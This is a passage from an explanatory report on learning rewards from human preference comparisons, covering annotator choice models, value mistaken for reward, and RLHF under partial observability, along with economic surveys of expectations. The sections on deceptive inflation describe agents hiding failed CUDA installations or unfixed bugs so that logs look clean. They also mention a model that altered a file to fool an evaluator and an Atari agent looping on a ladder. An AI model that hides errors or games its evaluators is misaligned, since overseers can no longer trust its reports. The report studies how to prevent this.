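The weight of 0.94 is strong evidence against partial return. The weight on the start is about halfway between the −1 that regret requires and the 0 that bootstrapped return requires, so it doesn't favour either. When Knox and colleagues used the comparisons to train reward functions, regret did at least as well as a version of bootstrapped return with the correct V. But they had taught everyone the rules and excluded anyone who seemed not to understand them, so the experiment provides little evidence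 about annotators like Ana.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a developer can recover an annotator's reward function from her choices between clips even if V, her estimate of the reward that will follow each clip, is wrong. Their proof of this result, the Alignment Theorem, assumes two axioms.

The first axiom is that some reward function represents what the annotator wants in the long run. Between any two endless futures, or gambles over them, she prefers the one with the higher expected total reward.

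The second axiom connects her choices between clips to those long-run preferences. She imagines some policy for the robot and some dynamics for the world, and she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the first clip followed by the future she imagines to the second clip followed by the future she imagines. This imagined future doesn't have to be accurate, but the share of time the robot eventually spends in each state must not depend on where it starts.

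The theorem shows that some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the annotator's choices between clips, and that in every such pair, r ranks endless futures the same way she does.

To prove the first part, add up the reward of a clip and of the future she imagines after it. Endless sums can be infinite, so measure each reward relative to r̄, the average reward per step in the imagined future. The total is

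Σ [r(s_t, a_t) − r̄] + V(s_T)

The future the annotator imagines settles into a steady pattern, so r̄ is the same after every clip. Her beliefs therefore affect only V and a constant subtracted from every reward.

The second part requires showing that no rival reward function fits Ana's choices equally well. If two clips end in the same state, they have the same V(s_T), so her beliefs about what happens next cancel out. Ana will prefer a three-step route to cell 5 over a five-step one, even if she is wrong about what happens afterward. To find out how good a middling action is, the developer asks Ana to compare a long clip that repeats it with a long clip that mixes the best and worst actions. If she is indifferent when 60% of the mixture is the best action, the middling action's reward is 60% of the way from the worst action's reward to the best's. Economists use gambles to measure utility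 in much the same way.

The proof allows clips with any sequence of states and actions, including ones a real robot could never produce, such as stepping left repeatedly without moving. With real clips, the developer has to be more careful about where they start. Suppose every action has a predictable result and both clips in each pair start in the same state. The developer could then add Φ(s) − Φ(s′) to the reward for every move from s to s′, add Φ to V, and predict exactly the same choices. This is the potential from the previous section, so the reward may not carry over to a new environment. Comparing clips with different starting states removes this ambiguity, because Φ(s₀) no longer cancels.

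Adding a constant to every reward can also change a robot's behaviour if its task can end. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 makes that reward +1, so the robot will avoid the goal for as long as it can. The same change makes no difference to a robot that runs forever. Knox and colleagues had this problem with partial return, because comparisons of equally long clips can't be used to determine the constant. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, the van trained on their human data scored −12.7 until they added clips that finished early. They set the reward after the end of a run to 0, which gave the other rewards a reference point.

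### How many comparisons it takes

Marklund and Van Roy also ran a simulation to test whether a practical algorithm could achieve what the theorem guarantees. Two simulated annotators want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. One knows about the walls, and the other thinks the grid wraps around and so values all the corners highly. Each annotator chooses between random three-step clips according to the bootstrapped return it assigns to each clip. The algorithm fits each annotator's choices separately, estimating a reward and a value for each of the 25 cells.

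It recovered the same reward function from both. In a deliberately hard version, where no two compared clips ended in the same cell, it needed about 15,000 comparisons per annotator to get the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is 1 and the worst cell is 0. Learning was slower when the researchers multiplied the annotator's values by 2, 4 or 8, because the choices then depended more on the future and less on the reward. It was faster when they made all clips end in the same cell, and this helped most when the values were large.

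The algorithm needed fifteen thousand comparisons to estimate 50 numbers in a world with only 25 cells. That is more than eight times as many comparisons as Knox's 50 participants provided in total. The simulated annotators also followed the choice model perfectly. The simulation therefore shows that the estimation method works if people choose by bootstrapped return, but it isn't evidence that they do.

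### When the developer assumes the wrong model

Developers rarely know how their annotators choose, so the consequences of a wrong guess matter. Marklund and Van Roy work out whether a developer with unlimited data would learn a reward function that matches the annotator's preferences. For annotators who choose by cumulative advantage, they assume that the developer knows the true dynamics.

| How the annotator chooses | Developer assumes partial return | Developer assumes cumulative advantage | Developer assumes bootstrapped return |
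|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes, even if her beliefs are false |

Assuming bootstrapped return is never worse than assuming partial return, because if the annotator ignores the future, the algorithm can set V to 0 everywhere, which makes the two equal.

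If a developer assumes that an annotator compares clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip, when she also considers what happens next, the developer can infer the wrong order of rewards. Suppose action a has a reward of 0 and leads to a state she values at 1, while action b has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state she values at −1. She prefers the clip with a, by 1 to −0.5. If the dataset contains many pairs like this, the developer will conclude that a has the higher reward. This can happen even if her estimates of the states' values are correct.

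A developer who assumes that preferences reflect cumulative advantage can mistake the move that looks better in a clip for the better decision. For example, staying in a good state might give a slightly negative reward and leaving it a reward of zero, while every action in a bad state gives −1. An annotator who considers only the reward in the clip slightly prefers leaving the good state. The developer concludes that leaving is the better decision, and the robot moves to the bad state.

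None of the assumptions works for an annotator who chooses by cumulative advantage and has false beliefs. But such an annotator judges each step by where she thinks it leads, even if the clip shows it leading somewhere else. Ana would have to approve of a robot bumping into the wall because she believes the move should have reached the treasure. If she instead judged the move by where the robot ended up, and gave credit only for improvement, a developer who assumed partial return would learn the reward r + V(s′) − V(s). Adding a difference in potential, V(s′) − V(s), doesn't change which policy is best, so the robot would still go to the treasure. We can't tell from the van experiment whether people judge moves by the expected or the actual result, because participants who knew the rules and saw predictable moves would choose the same way in either case.

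### Is it so bad to reward progress?

The choice between these models would matter less if partial return worked well enough in practice, which researchers dispute. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) finds that assuming partial return when annotators actually choose by regret often does little damage. If the annotators' beliefs are correct, the developer learns the advantage function and uses it as a reward. With perfect learning, the best policies stay the same. The robot may even learn faster, because it gets feedback on every step instead of waiting for the treasure.

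Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for annotators who choose by bootstrapped return. If such an annotator compares single steps from the same state, the reward for that state cancels, so the comparison depends only on the values of the two end states. A developer who assumes partial return will therefore learn the value function V and treat it as the reward. The trained system is then rewarded for being in a promising position, and can collect that reward repeatedly by staying there.

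They illustrate the danger with three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1 and a goal with a large reward. After the goal, the system returns to the waiting state, which usually takes a long time to leave. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1 in 15 chance of success. The best policy then earns an average of 1.12 per step. Relative to waiting, the stepping stone has a value of 16.8, although its reward is negative. If the learned reward is about 13% value and 87% true reward, a system that maximises it stays on the stepping stone for ever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

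The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about the start of the clip. An annotator who subtracts the value of the start rewards progress, so a system that goes round in a circle loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. An annotator who doesn't subtract it rewards being close to the goal. The people in the van experiment did some of each. With the fitted weights, the value terms in their score were

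0.94 V\*(s_T) − 0.53 V\*(s₀) = 0.53 [V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀)] + 0.41 V\*(s_T)

The 0.53 part harmlessly rewards progress, but the 0.41 part rewards being in a promising position, and it looks large enough to worry about.

Loops can cause problems even under a regret model of preferences, because algorithms learn the advantage function imperfectly. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the action it scored highest. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the task was supposed to end and whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total reward.

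Signs of the problem also appear in video games. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues see this as value mistaken for reward. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, trained on comparisons of transcripts. Treatment starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and gradually builds up to longer periods. A therapist rewarded for each short success, and not rewarded once the patient is cured and leaves, might never move on to longer periods. The theorem covers only the three-state example, though, and they leave a more general result to future work.

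### Where the separation breaks down

Bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs only if the reward depends on states that the developer observes. If an annotator cares about something missing from the record, such as an error that an AI assistant has hidden, her guess about it will affect her choices in ways that r and V can't represent properly.

The model also treats the annotator's beliefs about the world as fixed, but watching clips can change them. If Ana sees the robot hit the wall, she may stop believing that the row wraps around, and no single V will fit her choices both before and after. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling her as uncertain about the dynamics and updating her beliefs after each clip, but they leave this for later work. Pooling annotators raises a similar problem. Ana and Ben have the same reward function but need different V's, so a single V fitted to both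 will be wrong for each of them. The same would happen if they agreed about the walls but not about the robot's skill.

Asking people to compare whole trajectories would avoid much of this. Once the task is over, V(s_T) is 0 and the annotator has nothing left to forecast. If the two trajectories also start in the same state and actions have predictable results, all three models agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses whole trajectories partly to reduce errors from a wrong choice model, though its labels come from a simulation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies another approach, which is to train annotators to choose the way the algorithm assumes.

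### A single answer from a chatbot

In ordinary chatbot feedback, each clip is a single answer to a prompt, so the end state is just the prompt x followed by the answer y. Under bootstrapped return, the score of an answer is

score(x, y) = r(x, y) + V(x, y)

With a robot, the developer could isolate the reward by comparing different routes to the same end state, because V cancels. Two different answers never lead to the same end state, since each answer is part of its own, so V never cancels. The developer can subtract any amount c(x, y) from V and add it to r without changing any prediction, so no number of comparisons will show how much of the score is reward. Even the sum r + V is known only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

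Suppose an answer has a score of 3. It might be a joke that the annotator enjoyed (r = 3, V = 0) or dull advice about debt that she expects to save her money (r = 0, V = 3). It might also be harsh criticism of her essay that stings but that she thinks will improve her grade (r = −1, V = 4). If the developer knew it was the harsh criticism, they could look for a kinder way to give it.

Knowing the split between r and V still wouldn't separate an annotator's beliefs from her values, because V contains both. Of the two annotators who favoured treatment A, one overestimated how well it worked and the other found treatment B inconvenient. Recovery and inconvenience both come after the answer, so r is 0 for both annotators and all of A's lead of 0.4 is in V. With the robot, the developer could discard V because he had seen the reward and could work out the future for himself. He can't do that here,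 because everything the patient cares about happens after the answer.

Developers can still train on the sum, and Knox and colleagues offer a reason why this works as well as it does. Developers usually describe a chatbot's reward model as a reward function with the discount factor set to 0, so that nothing after the current answer counts, which seems odd for a system that holds long conversations. Knox and colleagues point out that the same code makes more sense if the scores are advantages, which already account for the future, so that the highest-scoring answer is the right choice. But the scores account for the future that the annotator expects, which may differ from what happens.

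To do better, the developer needs records that continue until something the annotator cares about happens. For advice about a thirty-year mortgage, they would have to cover many years, but for computer code he could add the results of running the program. Two conversations with different code might then both end with a program that passes its tests, and he could treat those endings as the same state if he assumed that annotators care only about the tests. He could then use an annotator's comparison of the two conversations to learn about the reward for what came before, such as how long the user had to wait.

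## Feedback from annotators who misread what the AI did

Viewers rewarded the simulated robot hand from the first section for hovering between the camera and a ball, because it seemed to be grasping the ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. Improving the view is the simplest remedy, but it isn't always possible. An AI agent can produce thousands of lines of logs, and annotators may lack the time or expertise to check them.

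Another option is to leave the view as it is and reinterpret the feedback. The viewers were right that grasping the ball was good, but they mistakenly believed the hand had grasped it. A developer who knew they believed this could treat their approval as approval of grasping instead of hovering, as Lang and Forré (2025) propose in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The viewers' mistake is about what the AI has already done. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this kind of mistake from mispredicting what will happen afterwards, which the previous section covers.

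### When bad behaviour looks good

Lang and colleagues work out what RLHF learns from annotators who see only part of the record. Write s for everything that happened in an episode, o for what the annotator saw, and G(s) for the return, which is the episode's total reward. B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o. Her score for the episode, which goes into the logistic formula, is the return she expects:

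score(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the annotator saw everything. With unlimited data, it therefore scores each episode by her judgment of the part she saw, and trains the agent to produce episodes that look good to her.

The hidden error message from the first section is an example of this problem. An agent installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. Success adds 10, failure subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the annotator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after installing the drivers and that it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure.

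| After installing the drivers | True return | What the log shows | Annotator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | Success | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error shown | −4 | Error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −5 | Nothing about CUDA | −2 |
| Agent stops | 1 | Nothing about CUDA | −2 |

Suppose CUDA has a 50% chance of installing. An agent that shows its errors gets an average return of 3.5, and one that hides them gets 3. But to the annotator, hiding errors appears to return an average of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. To prevent this, she would have to believe the chance of a hidden failure is above five in six whenever CUDA is missing from the log.

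Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if it looks better to the annotator than the truly best policy does, and she overestimates its returns by more on average. Here she overestimates each hidden failure by 3, and half of the attempts fail, so her average overestimate is 1.5, compared with 0 for the best policy. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

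Too much suspicion causes a different failure. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers. The annotator, however, is 90% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure, so she values stopping at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying the installation with error messages on is worth −2.5, and she estimates this correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt shows that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the annotator underestimates the agent's return by less than she would underestimate the best policy's, but the agent's true return is lower. They compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

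They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best to annotators is not the best policy. The proof assumes that a given state always looks the same to the annotator. For any policy, the average overestimate minus the average underestimate equals how good the policy looks minus how good it is. The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both. The same result applies to direct preference optimisation.

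The theorem doesn't show how often these failures happen in practice or how serious they are. An annotator who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would make no error on average even if she saw nothing. Real annotators don't know exactly how the agent behaves. There are signs of inflation in language models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of positive claims from 20.9% to 84.5% in cases where the truth was unknown. That resembles deceptive inflation, although the increase alone doesn't show that the annotators' limited view caused it. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which a language model altered a file and a simulated evaluator wrongly concluded that the model had completed a checklist.

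### Using what the annotator believes

A developer who knows the annotator's beliefs can sometimes work backwards from her scores to what she wants. Suppose a coding agent either fixes a bug, which is worth r₁ to her, or hides it, which is worth r₂. A clean log makes her 90% sure that the agent fixed the bug, and she gives the episode 0.8. So

0.9 r₁ + 0.1 r₂ = 0.8

This equation alone doesn't determine what she wants.

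| r₁ (fixed) | r₂ (hidden) | What she would want |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | The agent to fix the bug |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Either, because she doesn't care which |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | The agent to hide the bug |

Now suppose she sees a second episode, in which the log breaks off just before the tests. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent fixed the bug and an 80% chance that it hid it, and gives the episode −0.6:

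0.2 r₁ + 0.8 r₂ = −0.6

Multiplying the first equation by 8 and subtracting the second gives 7r₁ = 7, so r₁ = 1 and r₂ = −1. She wants the agent to fix the bug.

An ordinary reward model would give 0.8 to every episode with a clean log, including those in which the agent hid the bug. The developer can now give 1 to a real fix and −1 to a hidden bug. The annotator's beliefs don't have to be accurate for this to work. The equation uses the 10% chance she assigned to a hidden bug, even if agents actually hide bugs behind half of all clean logs.

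If she only compared the two episodes, the developer would learn the difference between her scores, 1.4, provided they knew how consistently she chooses. Since 1.4 = 0.7 × (r₁ − r₂), a fix must be worth 2 more than a hidden bug. The developer couldn't find r₁ and r₂ separately but wouldn't need to, because adding the same amount to both wouldn't change what the agent should do.

The method needs a way to tell real fixes from hidden bugs during training. Lang and colleagues assume the learning system sees the whole record even though the annotator doesn't. This is plausible if the record is just too long for her to read, but less plausible if nobody can tell whether the fix works.

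### What remains ambiguous when beliefs are known

A second view helps only if it changes the relative probabilities the annotator assigns to the possibilities. Another log that left her 90% sure would only repeat the first equation. In the CUDA example, some of these relative probabilities never change. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the annotator's choices reveal only an average of the rewards for the two cases. A reward function could fit all her choices while giving a very high reward to success with error messages off, as long as it gave ordinary success a reward low enough to keep the average the same. An agent trained on that reward function would switch off the messages.

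Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from an added constant, a return function G + G′ fits the annotator's choices as well as G if and only if G′ meets two conditions. G′ must be a total of rewards assigned to individual states, and its average under her beliefs must be zero for everything she could see. The potentials in the earlier sections could leave the best policy unchanged, but the ambiguity that remains here can make the best policy impossible to determine.

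The way rewards add up sometimes removes the ambiguity. In another of their examples, an agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for it. If NumPy installs, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after Python, but the other logs are unambiguous. Comparing the scores for doing nothing and for failing immediately shows how much a failure lowers the score. The developer can remove this penalty from the score for installing Python and then failing to get the value of installing Python and stopping. That leaves only one unknown in the ambiguous log, which the annotator's score for that log determines.

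Lang and colleagues tested the approach in simulation on four versions of these software examples, using a synthetic annotator whose beliefs they had set. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four. A version that used the annotator's beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the fourth and in one of the three successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. The learner had the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of episodes, so the results show that the calculation can work in tiny examples but do not show that it would work with real annotators.

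Developers also won't know anyone's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return function. How small they must be depends on how much the annotator's beliefs vary between views. In the bug example, if the developer thought the second log had left her 30% sure of a fix instead of 20%, they would get r₁ = 1.03 and r₂ = −1.3, which is close enough. But suppose the second log had left her 85% sure, so that she gave it 0.7, and the developer thought she was 95% sure. They would then solve

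0.9 r₁ + 0.1 r₂ = 0.8

0.95 r₁ + 0.05 r₂ = 0.7

and get r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 2.6. The same error of ten percentage points would now lead the developer to conclude that she wants the agent to hide bugs.

Collecting more labels wouldn't correct the errors caused by annotators misreading what the AI did. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) derive an upper bound on the reward error in a related setting, where the learning system sees only part of what happened and has to infer the rest. Part of the bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the part that comes from wrong inferences doesn't. They tested their theory only on synthetic data.

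### Errors the annotator could see but doesn't notice

Nobody who reads a log assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events behind it, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. Lang and Forré instead assume that an annotator thinks about features, such as whether code is simple or has a security flaw. An ontology, in their terms, gives the true strength of each feature in an episode. The annotator has her own belief about each strength, and each feature has a reward R. The true return and her score are then

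G(s) = Σ (true strength of feature in s) × R(feature)

score(o) = Σ (believed strength of feature in o) × R(feature)

This also covers an annotator who sees everything but doesn't understand it. In one of their examples, a reviewer judges code by whether it has a security flaw, a syntax error, a simple design and valid output. She reviews four pieces of code and misses the only security flaw among them. Her scores therefore give no information about how much she dislikes security flaws, so even a reward function that favours them fits her scores.

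A fifth piece of code looks the same to her as the earlier piece whose flaw she missed, except that she notices a security flaw in it. The difference between her scores for the two pieces is the reward for a security flaw. The developer can use that difference to lower the earlier piece's score too, even if she never discovers that she missed its flaw.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the annotator's scores determine the return of every possible episode, meaning that any two sets of rewards that predict the same scores also give every episode the same return. By their Theorem 2.11, the model is complete if the true features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the features the annotator believed were present in the things she judged. If the developer knows nothing about the rewards in advance, this condition is also necessary.

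The weights can be negative. In the bug example, with "fixed" and "hidden" as the features, a real fix is 8/7 times the first view minus 1/7 times the second. Applying these weights to her scores gives 8/7 × 0.8 − 1/7 × (−0.6) = 1, which is r₁. In practice, the condition requires the annotator to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes.

Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. In another of their examples, a child's enjoyment of a story depends on four features, and the developer can work out how much she likes each one from her ratings of four suitably varied stories. If the developer already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons just as strongly, three stories can be enough.

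The completeness theorem is proved, but these are invented examples with known beliefs. The theorem assumes that the annotator can state her scores directly and that the value of an episode is a weighted sum of its features. People may not judge code this way, since a security flaw might matter much more in a program that runs than in one that doesn't.

### Replacing the annotator's beliefs with a model's

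A developer is unlikely to know an annotator's full list of features, let alone how strongly she believes each one is present. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model can replace hers. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and annotator scores that the other allows. They prove in Theorem 3.2 that if a model covers the annotator's true one and is also complete, any rewards that fit her feedback under it will give the correct return for every episode. The developer then doesn't need to know her true model. However, a covering model can leave more ambiguity than the true one, so it may not be complete even if hers is.

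One example uses a hand and a button on a 2-by-2 grid. The annotator sees the grid from below and can't tell which row anything is in. She wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care about the scene's orientation. The developer's model treats all 16 arrangements separately, but gives rotations and mirror images the same reward and rewards only pressing. This model covers hers and is complete. Without the rule about rotations and mirror images, it could reward pressing in one arrangement and penalise it equally in the mirror image. The two look identical to her, so her scores would never reveal the error.

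For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build chatbots. The procedure has three steps:

1. Show what the annotator saw to a model that stands in for her understanding, and record its internal activations.
2. Fit a linear function, called a reward probe, that predicts her scores from those activations.
3. Apply the same probe to the activations of a capable model that reads the full record.

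If the annotator is only missing information, the same reward model can both learn from the annotator's feedback and score the agent. This is almost ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model's input is limited to what the annotator saw. It gets the full record later, when it scores the agent. The change is simple, and a developer could try it without measuring anyone's beliefs.

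If the annotator lacks expertise, the model standing in for her has to miss the same things she does. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it, but they call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model told to imitate a reviewer might leave a security flaw out of its answer even though its activations still represent the flaw. The probe would then connect the annotator's approval to the flaw, which is the mistake the method is supposed to prevent.

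The proposal also requires a linear translation from the model's activations to the annotator's features, and the translation has to work for her mistaken beliefs as well as for the facts. Research on sparse autoencoders, which turn activations into features that people can interpret, makes it plausible that a linear translation exists but doesn't show that it would work for mistaken beliefs. Using comparisons instead of direct scores would weaken the theoretical guarantee, because the total strength of a model's activations varies from one input to another.

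Lang and Forré don't test the proposal to use a foundation model as a stand-in for annotators, and neither do the 2024 simulations, in which the researchers specified the beliefs themselves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that methods for modelling evaluators' beliefs need those beliefs to be hand-specified or measurable, which limits their use in open-ended tasks. A foundation model that reproduced annotators' misunderstandings would remove much of this limitation. Lang and Forré suggest starting with synthetic annotators whose beliefs are known, and using sparse autoencoders to check which features the stand-in model registers. To compare the model with real reviewers, a developer could give both of them code with known security flaws and check whether they miss the same flaws.

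## Surveys that measure expectations alongside choices

A more direct way to find out what people believe is to ask them. Economists resisted this for decades, on the principle that a researcher should trust what people do and ignore what they say. One of the economists who changed their minds was Charles Manski. In *Adolescent Econometricians* (Manski, 1993) he makes the case with a single formula. A teenager's choice about schooling, c, depends on the return she expects from it, r:

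c = f(r)

Here f is her decision rule, which contains her preferences. A researcher who sees both c and r for many teenagers can work out f. One who sees only c has to assume r, and each assumption gives a different f.

Economists had made several assumptions about what students believe without checking them. Richard Freeman assumed in 1971 that students expect to earn the average income of an earlier cohort. Robert Willis and Sherwin Rosen assumed in 1979 that students know how their income depends on their ability. Manski and David Wise had assumed that students compare their test scores with the average at each college. Manski thought it unlikely that teenagers knew the true returns to schooling, since economists had studied them for 30 years and still disagreed about how to measure them.

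He also showed how badly a wrong assumption about people's expectations can mislead. Suppose college would raise an able student's income by 60% and a less able student's by 20%. Neither knows that ability matters, so both look at the average graduate and expect 40%. If they like studying equally, they are equally likely to enrol. An economist who assumes that students know their own returns will see that those with the most to gain enrol no more often than the others, and conclude that teenagers don't care about money. That conclusion is wrong, because more of them would enrol if graduate pay rose for everyone.

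*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) gives a second example, from a laboratory game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which many economists read as a taste for fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, who are either selfish or fair-minded and hold one of three beliefs about which offers will be accepted. Four of the six offer half, including two of the three selfish ones, who do so because they expect a low offer to be rejected.

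### Asking for a percentage

Older surveys asked whether an event was "very likely" or "not too likely". People use these words differently, and a researcher can't put them into an expected utility formula. In 1966 the economist Thomas Juster asked consumers for the probability that they would buy a car or an appliance, and found that their answers predicted purchases better than yes-or-no answers did. Economists largely ignored the idea for 25 years.

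Surveys now routinely ask people for the "percent chance" that something will happen. The Survey of Economic Expectations, which Manski designed with Jeff Dominitz, began by explaining the scale and having people practise by giving the chance of rain tomorrow. It then asked about events such as losing a job. For income, the interviewer asked for the lowest and highest amounts the person thought possible, chose four thresholds in that range, and asked for the chance of earning less than each. The researchers fitted a smooth distribution to the four answers.

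Most people are willing to answer, and they give chances other than 0, 50 and 100, contrary to what sceptics had predicted, though they usually round to the nearest 5. Their accuracy depends on the subject. Men in the 1994 survey put their chance of losing their job within a year at 15% on average, and 18% of the men in the next year's sample had spent time out of work and looking for a job. But the men also put their chance of being burgled at 16% on average, and only 5% of the next sample had been burgled.

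Surveys of expectations only need to record what people believe, even if those beliefs are inaccurate. A more serious worry is that the answers also reflect what people value. On average, Americans aged 15 and 16 gave themselves a 20% chance of dying before they turned 20, when the historical rate was 0.4%. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, suggests that the teenagers may have confused how likely death was with how bad it would be. If so, a researcher who treats the 20% as a belief is still mixing beliefs with preferences. Manski doesn't think the evidence settles the matter, because people are not similarly pessimistic about losing their job or their health insurance.

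An answer of 50% is also hard to interpret, since some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Manski and Francesca Molinari investigated this by asking 552 Americans for their chance of living to 75 and then asking what they had meant by the answer. 264 said they had given an exact number, and another 248 had a range in mind, on average 17.6 percentage points wide.

A range that wide can change what the analyst infers. If the driver from earlier in the report gives the bridge an 80% chance of being open, the analyst infers that she neither likes nor dislikes crossing it. But if her 80% stands for anything from 71% to 89%, the inferred reward for crossing lies between +0.9 and −0.9. Once she knew the bridge was open, she might take it on as many as 71% of her trips or as few as 29%. Manski recommends letting people answer with either a number or a range, which would at least show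 the analyst how imprecise their answers are.

### Putting the answers into a choice model

Once researchers have the percentages, they can use them in place of assumed probabilities. Person i's score for option A is then

score(A) = Σ P_i(outcome | A) × u(outcome) + taste for A

The survey supplies every P_i. The researcher puts the scores into the logistic formula and searches for the utilities u that make people's actual choices most probable. As Manski points out, this works even if people's beliefs are wrong, provided they report them faithfully. The researcher still has to assume something about how tastes vary across the population.

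Adeline Delavande used this approach to study contraception. She asked a small sample of sexually active young women in Chicago how likely pregnancy, side effects and sexually transmitted infections would be with each of several methods, then combined their answers with data on the methods they used. Koşar and O'Dea's (2022) review of the field, *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, reports that the women's beliefs varied widely and that assuming they all knew the true risks led to different estimates of what they wanted.

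The review describes other studies in which measured beliefs changed the conclusion. In a 2014 study, Yang Wang found that smokers underestimate how much smoking shortens their lives. If a model assumes that smokers know the risk, their choice to smoke implies that they are very impatient. When the model uses their measured beliefs instead, they appear substantially more patient.

Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman surveyed families in an American school district whose school choice system rewarded strategic applications. Parents did better if they could guess their child's chance of getting into each school, but many guessed wrong. Using the parents' stated beliefs, the researchers estimated that families would gain from a system in which it is always best to rank schools honestly. If they had assumed that parents knew the chances, they would have concluded that the same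 change would hurt families.

Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues asked undergraduates what they expected to earn in different occupations and how likely they were to enter each one, then recorded which jobs they took after graduating. Expected earnings differed a great deal between students, who tended to enter occupations where they personally expected to gain. A model that assigned everyone the average earnings in each occupation would have to attribute the differences in their choices to taste.

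Measured beliefs still aren't enough if the researcher sees only one choice. Annotator 1, from the first section, favoured treatment A by 0.4 and believed that A was 0.4 more likely to work than B. Write u for the value she puts on recovery and c for anything else she likes about A. Then

0.4 = 0.4u + c

She might care only about recovery (u = 1, c = 0) or not care about it at all (u = 0, c = 0.4). Learning the true success rates reverses both gaps, which gives the researcher a second equation:

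−0.4 = −0.4u + c

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.8 = 0.8u, so u = 1 and c = 0. She cares only about recovery.

### Changing beliefs to isolate tastes

Wiswall and Zafar's *Determinants of College Major Choice* (2011) measured students' expectations about different majors alongside their likely choices. In May and June 2010, 501 New York University undergraduates took a 90-minute online survey that paid $30, and the study analysed 488 of their responses. The survey gave five options: business and economics, engineering and computer science, humanities and other social sciences, natural sciences and maths, and dropping out. For each option, students estimated what they would earn just after graduating, at 30 and at 45. They also ranked their ability from 1 to 100 and gave their chances of working and of marrying. To measure likely choices, the survey asked for the percent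 chance that they would end up with each option.

The survey then showed students what Americans with each kind of degree actually earned and how much they worked, and asked them again about their own prospects. Many students' earlier estimates had been far off. On average, they had overestimated the pay of women with business and economics degrees by 31% and that of men with the same degrees by 17%.

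To see what the second round of answers adds, write π_k for a student's chance of graduating in subject k, a_k for her ability in it, and V_k for how good she expects life after that degree to be. Her taste for the subject is γ_k, and h is a subject that serves as the point of comparison. Before she sees the figures,

log(π_k / π_h) = α (log a_k − log a_h) + (V_k − V_h) + (γ_k − γ_h) + error

Wiswall and Zafar write one equation for a student's plans before she sees new information and another for her plans afterward, then subtract the first from the second. Her tastes are the same in both equations, so they cancel, leaving an equation that relates the change in her plans to the change in her beliefs.

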